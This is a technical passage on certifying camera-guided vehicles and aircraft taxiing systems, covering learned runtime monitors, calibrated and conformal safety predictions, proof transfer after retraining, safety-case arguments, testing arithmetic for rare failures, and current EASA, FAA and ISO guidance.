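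The vehicle cannot measure everything in the program, such as the exact position of other cars. Mitra and colleagues describe a method by Torfah and colleagues that learns a monitor from simulated runs. The monitor uses only quantities the vehicle can measure to predict whether it is about to leave its domain, so that a simpler controller or a human can take over in time.

For the taxiing aircraft, researchers ran 500 simulations with TaxiNet and recorded whether the aircraft would soon stray too far from the centre line in each. They then fitted a decision tree to the time of day, the weather and the starting position, and weighted the training to penalise missed dangers more than false alarms. The tree raised most of its alarms in clear weather between noon and 6 p.m., because the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. It raised far fewer under heavy cloud.

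The aircraft still left the runway in many runs near the 1,000-foot markers, where black skid marks covered the centre line. The first monitor had no information about skid marks. A second version did, and it switched to a safe controller after ten time steps on the marks. The network had the same weakness in both cases, but the monitor could warn of it only after someone had added skid marks to its inputs. The learned monitor is also affected by the simulator's faults, since any statistical guarantee about its error rate applies only to runs from that simulator.

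### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

If a proof exists, a monitor can check whether its assumptions still hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-step method for doing this.

1. Verify the system and write down the assumptions that the proof needs, for example A₁ (the vehicle started in a state from which it can stay safe) and A₂ (the measurements fit the assumed equations of motion and noise).
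2. Build a monitor for each assumption that outputs the probability that it holds. Recorded runs are used to calibrate the monitors, so that an assumption holds in about 80% of the cases in which its monitor outputs 0.8.
3. Combine the outputs according to the logic of the proof. If the proof needs both assumptions, the simplest choice is the product. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give a combined confidence of 0.72.

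The combined monitor's output estimates the probability that the vehicle will stay safe, with an average error of at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. The term e₁ bounds how often the vehicle stays safe although its behaviour lies outside the model, e₂ bounds how often it stays safe although the assumptions are violated, and e₃ is the monitor's own error. A cautious proof can make e₂ large, because its assumptions exclude many situations in which the vehicle would have stayed safe, and the monitor then raises unnecessary alarms. If only overestimates of safety matter, the bound reduces to e₃, because the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold.

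If two monitors are each wrong by at most 0.05 and their outputs each have a variance of 0.04, the product of their outputs has an average error of at most 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.0025, or about 0.14. This bound requires the two monitored assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known. A common cause would violate this condition, such as a strong current that affects both an underwater vehicle's position and its sensors.

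Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a car that must climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. In the table, "ranking" is the probability that a randomly chosen safe case receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Gap" is the average difference between the stated confidence and observed frequency of safe outcomes.

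| Monitor | Hill: ranking | Hill: gap | Pipeline: ranking | Pipeline: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Second assumption only | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

The product was clearly better than either monitor on the hill and slightly better on the pipeline. It still ranked the unsafe case above the safe one in about one pair out of five. In its worst range of outputs, it overstated the chance of safety by 18 percentage points on both systems. Squaring the product removed this overstatement on the pipeline but increased the average gap there. On the hill, squaring hardly reduced the overstatement.

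### Predicting danger from the images

Mao and colleagues predict safety directly from the last few camera images, without a proof. Some of their networks classify the situation as safe or unsafe in one step, while others first forecast future camera images and then classify the forecast. The table gives the share of unsafe situations that the networks predicted to be safe, from the best to the worst of eight designs.

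| System | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 17–29% (60 frames ahead) | 34–54% (180 frames) |
| Cart with pole | 3–15% (10 frames) | 28–46% (30 frames) |
| Donkey Car | 25–41% (30 frames) | 37–48% (90 frames) |

Mao and colleagues conclude that a network should output a probability of safety instead of a yes or no. They calibrate these probabilities on separate data. When the simplest design predicted the racing car's safety 180 frames ahead, calibration reduced the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities from 14 percentage points to less than 1. As a yes-or-no predictor, the same design missed 54% of the unsafe situations. A well-calibrated predictor can still fail to distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones. For example, one that always gives a 70% chance of safety is perfectly calibrated if 70% of situations are safe, but it gives no warning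 of the unsafe ones.

A conformal calculation then adds a margin to each probability. The target coverage was 95%, and on test data the margins contained the true calibration error 96% of the time for the racing car and the cart and 98.5% for the Donkey Car. The margins averaged 9 percentage points for the racing car, 4 for the cart and 6 for the Donkey Car. The theorem guarantees coverage only on average over a group of predictions from the same source of data, not for a single frame or a new season. The method fixes the margin for each range of probabilities in advance, so a network that is confidently wrong will receive the same margin as one that is confidently right, although Mao and colleagues expect the margins to widen in unfamiliar situations.

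### Proofs after retraining

Engineers usually respond to lost accuracy by retraining the network on recent images. This produces a different network, so a proof about the old one doesn't apply to it. How much of the verification has to be redone depends on the kind of guarantee.

- The correctness of a perception contract involves only the controller and the dynamics, so it survives. Engineers have to check conformance again.
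- An image generator that imitates the camera remains usable, unless its training involved the old network. The proof that runs through the perception network has to be repeated, which for the grey braking benchmark took 1,043 GPU-hours.
- Confusion matrices and conformal bounds have to be computed again. The old labelled images will do if they still represent the conditions of use and the retraining didn't include them. The images on which the old network failed are the most tempting ones to train on, and after that they can no longer serve for calibration.

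According to Mitra and colleagues, how to transfer proofs between versions of a network in a vision-based loop is an important open question. The only work they mention on it is preliminary and deals with traditional closed-loop systems.

The simplest way to transfer the old proof to a new network is to use the proof's slack. If the old network's estimate is off by at most ε and the new network's estimate never differs from it by more than η, the new estimate is off by at most ε + η. In the worked example from "Perception error as a disturbance in a dynamical system", the vehicle settles within 0.6 m of its line. With η = 0.2 m, this bound becomes 0.8 m, still far below a limit of 8 m, and nobody has to repeat the proof about the loop.

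A verifier can bound η by passing the same set of images through both networks at once. Suppose the old network computes 2.00x and the new one 2.01x, with x between −1 and 1. Separate bounds on the two outputs allow a difference of up to 4.01. Subtracting one expression from the other first leaves 0.01x, so the difference is at most 0.01. This works best for small updates. A network retrained for winter should differ from its predecessor on winter images, so η will be large there, and those conditions need a separate proof.

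For a classifier, a statistical counterpart needs no labels. When two networks give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so their accuracies can differ by no more than the share of images on which they disagree. If they disagree on 300 of 10,000 recent images, their accuracies on that set differ by at most three percentage points, and labelling only those 300 shows which network is better and by how much. Unlabelled images can therefore bound the change in accuracy from replacing a network, but not from a change in operating conditions.

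An updated network can be more accurate overall and still fail on images that the old network got right. If the number of errors on these 10,000 images falls from 200 to 150, up to 125 of the 150 may be new, and some may occur in states where the old network was reliable and the controller has no room for error. The 300 labelled disagreements would also show which errors are new.

Some methods change the network during operation. Mao and colleagues generate several altered versions of each incoming image, for example rotated or with different contrast, and adjust the network slightly so that its outputs agree and become more confident. On strongly shifted images, this reduced the share of missed dangers from 53% to 7% for the racing car, from 22% to 17% for the cart and from 18% to 9% for the Donkey Car. Because the method uses no labels, it rewards agreement even on a wrong answer. It also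 adjusts the network separately for every image, producing 72,000 slightly different networks an hour at twenty images a second. A proof about the original network doesn't cover these adjusted networks unless it also bounds the adjustments.

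## From proofs to a safety case

Even a proof that still holds after retraining is only part of the justification for allowing a vehicle onto a road or taxiway. Engineers present the full justification in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a large claim, such as "this aircraft can taxi by camera at this airport", into smaller ones until each is supported by something a reviewer can inspect, such as a proof, a test report or a maintenance record.

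### The argument in five premises

For a vehicle that steers by camera, the methods described so far support an argument of this form:

1. The verified property captures safety, so any unacceptable harm would violate it.
2. The dynamics model is conservative: it contains every motion the real vehicle can make.
3. On a trip under the sampled conditions, perception stays within the verified abstraction, such as an error bound or a contract, with probability at least 1 − δ.
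4. The vehicle operates only under the conditions from which engineers sampled their data.
5. The software that runs on the vehicle is the software that engineers analysed.

Therefore the risk per trip is below a stated target.

Let ω be the probability that a trip leaves the sampled conditions without anyone noticing. If the premises about the property, the dynamics and the software are true, then

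risk per trip ≤ δ + ω

With δ = 0.1% and ω = 0.2%, at most three trips in 1,000 end in harm. If the abstraction is a Markov model that itself allows a failure probability β, the bound increases by β.

The premises about the property, the dynamics and the software are each true or false for the whole fleet, so they don't have a failure rate of this kind. If a reviewer is 99% sure that the dynamics model is conservative, the remaining 1% is the chance that the proof applies to none of the aircraft. A proof that the risk is one in a billion can't by itself convince this reviewer that the risk is that low.

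Engineers can also work backwards from a requirement on the whole system. Mitra and colleagues describe PACTI, a tool that takes this requirement, a minimum probability of meeting it, and the controller's contract. It then computes the contract that perception must satisfy, including how often perception may violate it.

### Evidence about the property and the motion

To support the claim that a property captures safety, engineers list the ways the vehicle could cause harm and check that the property rules out each one. The taxiing property requires the aircraft to stay within 10 m of the centre line. But each wing of a Cessna 208B extends about 8 m from the aircraft's centre, so an aircraft 6 m off the line satisfies the property even though one wingtip is 14 m from the line and could hit a parked fuel truck. Ruling out that collision requires another property and a network that detects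 trucks.

Khlaaf and Ryan doubt that engineers can finish such a list for a car's perception system, because its specification has no natural limits. A property of the closed loop avoids part of this difficulty, but people still have to decide which distances and speeds are dangerous. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to make this judgement an explicit part of certification. The FAA's "overarching properties" include intent, which means that the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour. Tambon and colleagues found that few had adopted the approach, which is hard to enforce because it lacks a clear checklist.

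The evidence for the dynamics model, which comes from physics and test tracks, is usually the strongest in the argument, but it also depends on conditions. In the braking benchmark, a car at 20 m/s can stop in about 25 m. If a wet road limits its braking to 5 m/s², it needs 40 m. A proof that assumes the stronger braking does not apply on the wet road, even if the network estimates every distance perfectly.

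### Evidence about perception and its conditions

Support for the premise about perception comes from labelled data, and the amount needed depends on the kind of bound. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to bound the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error during development and its error in operation. In its guidance, EASA quotes a classical bound, which at 95% confidence becomes

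gap < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + 3) / n )

Here n is the number of training images and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a family of networks can reproduce. If n is one million and d is 100,000, which is low for a perception network, the bound is 0.55. A network that gets 1% of its training images wrong might get 56% wrong in use. Lowering the bound to one percentage point would take about 12 billion images.

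EASA concludes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. It points instead to bounds from a separate test set, which don't depend on the size of the network. About 15,000 independent test images are enough for a gap of one percentage point at 95% confidence, by the square-root formula from "Contracts between perception and control". The test set must share no data point with the training data and should ideally consist of real recordings, with synthetic ones added where appropriate, for example at the limits of operation. If the developers revise the network after a poor result, they may need a new test set.

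All of this assumes that the test images represent the conditions of use. According to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center, EASA requires developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the operational design domain, which is difficult with existing methods when the domain has many parameters. If ten parameters, such as the height of the sun, cloud cover and the state of the surface, have five levels each, there are 9.8 million combinations. Engineers need 59 images without a violation to show at 95% confidence that at least 95% of estimates conform in one combination, so testing every combination would take 576 million images. Dividing the domain more coarsely requires fewer images but can hide a gap, as an average over bright and dark images did for TaxiNet.

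The evidence also depends on where the system operates. EASA notes that a function approved for one airport may need a new approval for another. The developer can reuse the evidence about the network's architecture, but has to revisit the data, the generalisation bounds and the robustness tests. "Accuracy after deployment" covers shifts in operating conditions that happen without a deliberate move.

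### Evidence about the software

Conventional aviation standards give detailed instructions for checking that software does what its designers specified. One common check measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this check loses its value for neural networks. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single image can yield 100% coverage.

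Ordinary programming errors matter too. Khlaaf and Ryan ran a commercial bug finder on the source code of the object detector YOLO. They found many places where the program releases memory without checking that the operation is valid, which could cause it to load incorrect but plausible weights and leave the car driving with an unverified network. In a demonstration program, two processes could access the same image buffer at once, which could corrupt the image during classification and cause the detector to miss objects. Such tools work on C and C++ code, but Khlaaf and Ryan found almost none for Python, which many machine-learning frameworks use.

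Before installing a network in a vehicle, developers often delete weak connections or round the weights so that it fits on a small onboard computer. EASA requires them to document any such step and assess its effect. A bound on the difference between the original and modified networks, like the one used after retraining, can form part of that assessment. EASA's guidance also rules out networks that continue to learn in service, which would probably exclude Mao and colleagues' method of adjusting the network to each image.

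### How many trials a rare failure needs

If a trial fails with probability p, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls below 5% once pn exceeds ln 20, which is about 3. So n trials without a failure support the following claim at 95% confidence:

p < 3/n

To show that a system fails less than once in a million trials, engineers need about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total. Strictly, they have to restart the count after any change to the network.

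Certification rules for large passenger aircraft set stricter limits on more severe failures. The table shows the usual limits and how much testing would be needed to demonstrate that a system meets them.

| Severity of the failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

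Three billion hours are about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years.

Published perception studies report much higher error rates. TaxiNet assigned 38% of images to the wrong offset class, and the detector in Badithela's chapter missed about a third of pedestrians. These are rates per image, so they are not directly comparable with a limit per flight hour. At 72,000 images an hour, the limit would allow only one error in 72 trillion images if every error caused a catastrophe. No network is close to that accurate, but none needs to be, because the control loop corrects most single errors.

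Rates per trip make a fairer comparison. Suppose each flight lasts two hours and includes one camera-guided trip along the taxiway. The limit for a major failure then allows one failure in 50,000 trips. A conformal bound with 95% coverage allows a violation on one trip in 20, which is 2,500 times as many. The actual risk of failure may be far lower, since a violation need not lead to a failure, but the bound doesn't establish that. A finite conformal bound for one violation in 50,000 trips requires at least 49,999 calibration trips, and the limit for a catastrophic failure would require almost 500 million.

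Makers of conventional aircraft software follow a development process that is stricter when a failure would be more severe, and they trace the code back to written requirements. They don't demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing either. Nobody can trace the weights of a perception network to requirements, so its safety case depends much more on measured performance.

### Redundancy and common causes

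A proof can reduce the number of trials needed if it shows that harm requires several errors at once. Suppose a car brakes whenever its camera or its lidar detects an obstacle, and each sensor misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss one obstacle in a million. Engineers could then test each sensor on about 3,000 obstacles instead of testing the pair on three million.

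Misses often have a common cause, such as fog. If a share b of each sensor's misses comes from causes that affect both, the probability that both miss an obstacle is

b·p + ((1 − b)·p)²

where p is the miss rate of a single sensor. The table gives the number of obstacles per million that all sensors miss, and adds a third sensor with the same miss rate and the same common causes.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two sensors | Three sensors |
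|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |

Even if only 1% of misses have a common cause, the pair misses obstacles eleven times as often as the calculation with independent misses suggests, and a third sensor hardly helps. Separate tests of the sensors can't reveal the problem. In a joint test with 3,000 obstacles, the chance of seeing even one miss with a common cause is only 3%. To establish by testing alone that joint misses are as rare as one in a million, engineers would again need three million joint trials.

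Developers can make common-cause failures less likely by combining sensors that work on different physical principles, such as a camera and radar. Two networks that use the same camera are more likely to fail together, especially if they were trained on the same recordings, because both may fail on anything those recordings lack. Repeated images likewise help less when errors persist from frame to frame.

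Braking on any detection also adds up the false alarms. If each sensor raises one in 1,000 situations, the pair raises up to two.

### What regulators ask for in late 2026

In 2021, after reviewing 217 papers, Tambon and colleagues wrote that no method existed for certifying software with machine learning. Regulators and standards bodies have since produced a good deal of guidance, much of it still in draft.

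EASA's main guidance for systems that assist people or share tasks with them is Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper*, published in March 2024. EASA expects formal methods to be a promising way to meet its objective of robustness under adverse conditions, but finds that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations", meaning checks around individual inputs. It suggests one modest use, in which a solver searches for inputs that mislead the network and developers add them to the training data. EASA also requires tests in conditions such as snow and fog and on inputs from outside the operational design domain.

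A proposed Issue 3, on which EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI and also covers operations with no human present. EASA (2026) advises aviation authorities to ask applicants how they will detect and manage degraded performance and data drift once an approved system is in service.

The guidance is not yet law. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA says the proposal is meant to support AI in the aviation domains that the Act covers and to prepare a framework for others. Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that the agency was moving toward requirements for specific domains in September.

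EASA had already examined formal methods in ForMuLA, a study with the avionics maker Collins Aerospace that ended in April 2023. The test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, for use in ground maintenance. In its summary, EASA reports that formal and statistical methods helped to check data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they can handle large models. Because a bearing estimator is much easier to verify than a camera network, the study supports using formal methods as one source of evidence in certification but provides little evidence about whether they could verify perception.

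The aviation industry's own standard is unfinished. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, is writing ARP6983, which will appear in Europe as ED-324. The draft covers dataset quality, training, and verification of the trained model against its requirements. In August 2025, when the committee was working through about 1,800 comments, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

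Its scope shows how far the industry currently trusts such evidence. The first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled data before deployment. It also excludes aviation's two most rigorous development levels, A and B, which apply to catastrophic and hazardous failures. EASA has set the same limit for its first approvals. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the learned part gets no reduction in rigour for being a small part of a larger system, so developers can't avoid the limit that way.

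The FAA instead objects that the draft emphasises the development process over tests of the finished product. It wants developers to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the trained model, including its expected error, the confidence in that figure, its sensitivity to changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Conformal bounds and network verification could supply evidence for some of these. The FAA's pathfinder project was again simple. Collins Aerospace used a compact neural network to replace a slow algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The old algorithm can provide a right answer for every input, but a perception network has no such reference.

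For cars, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It extends two existing standards to AI: ISO 26262, on faults in vehicle electronics, and ISO 21448, on hazards that arise when nothing is broken. It calls for an assurance argument and covers the data used for development and measures during operation. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. It calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds in service. For the premise about perception, an indicator could be the share of frames in which camera and lidar distances differ by more than the contract allows. Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor UL 4600 requires a formal proof or sets a maximum error rate for perception.

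### The dispute over real-world guarantees

The argument about camera-guided vehicles is part of a wider dispute about whether a proof can guarantee anything about the physical world. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia and colleagues treat modelling the environment as a hard engineering problem. They propose identifying the assumptions a proof depends on and monitoring whether they hold during operation.

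Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Seshia, extend this programme to AI systems in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach combines a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. The guarantee is explicitly relative to the world model.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this qualification removes most of the guarantee's value. Proofs derive consequences from completely specified rules, and physics, chemistry and biology lack such rules for the situations that matter. He doubts that, even with perfect rules, anyone could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. He is mainly arguing against the hope that proofs will soon protect people from major AI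 threats.

A partial reply is that a safety proof doesn't need complete physics or exact measurements. The vehicle in "Perception error as a disturbance in a dynamical system" stays near its line for every starting point in a range and every wind push of up to W, so the proof needs only a bound on the wind's effect, not a weather forecast. Engineers have long designed bridges with simplified models and a safety margin.

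The claim that the wind never pushes harder than W rests on observation, so the rule of three applies to it as well. If engineers have recorded 1,000 independent hours without a stronger push, they can claim at 95% confidence only that fewer than three hours in 1,000 contain one. The proof can't make the whole argument stronger than that claim. A monitor can detect a stronger push, but the vehicle still needs time and a safe way to react.

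The strength of Dickson's objection therefore depends on what the model has to describe. The objection is weakest for the motion of a braking car, where a few measurable quantities determine the outcome and engineers have decades of test results. An AI system that could cause harm by persuading people or designing molecules has no comparable list of quantities. Learned perception lies in between, because a few numbers describe the error but nobody has an equation for the images that cause it.
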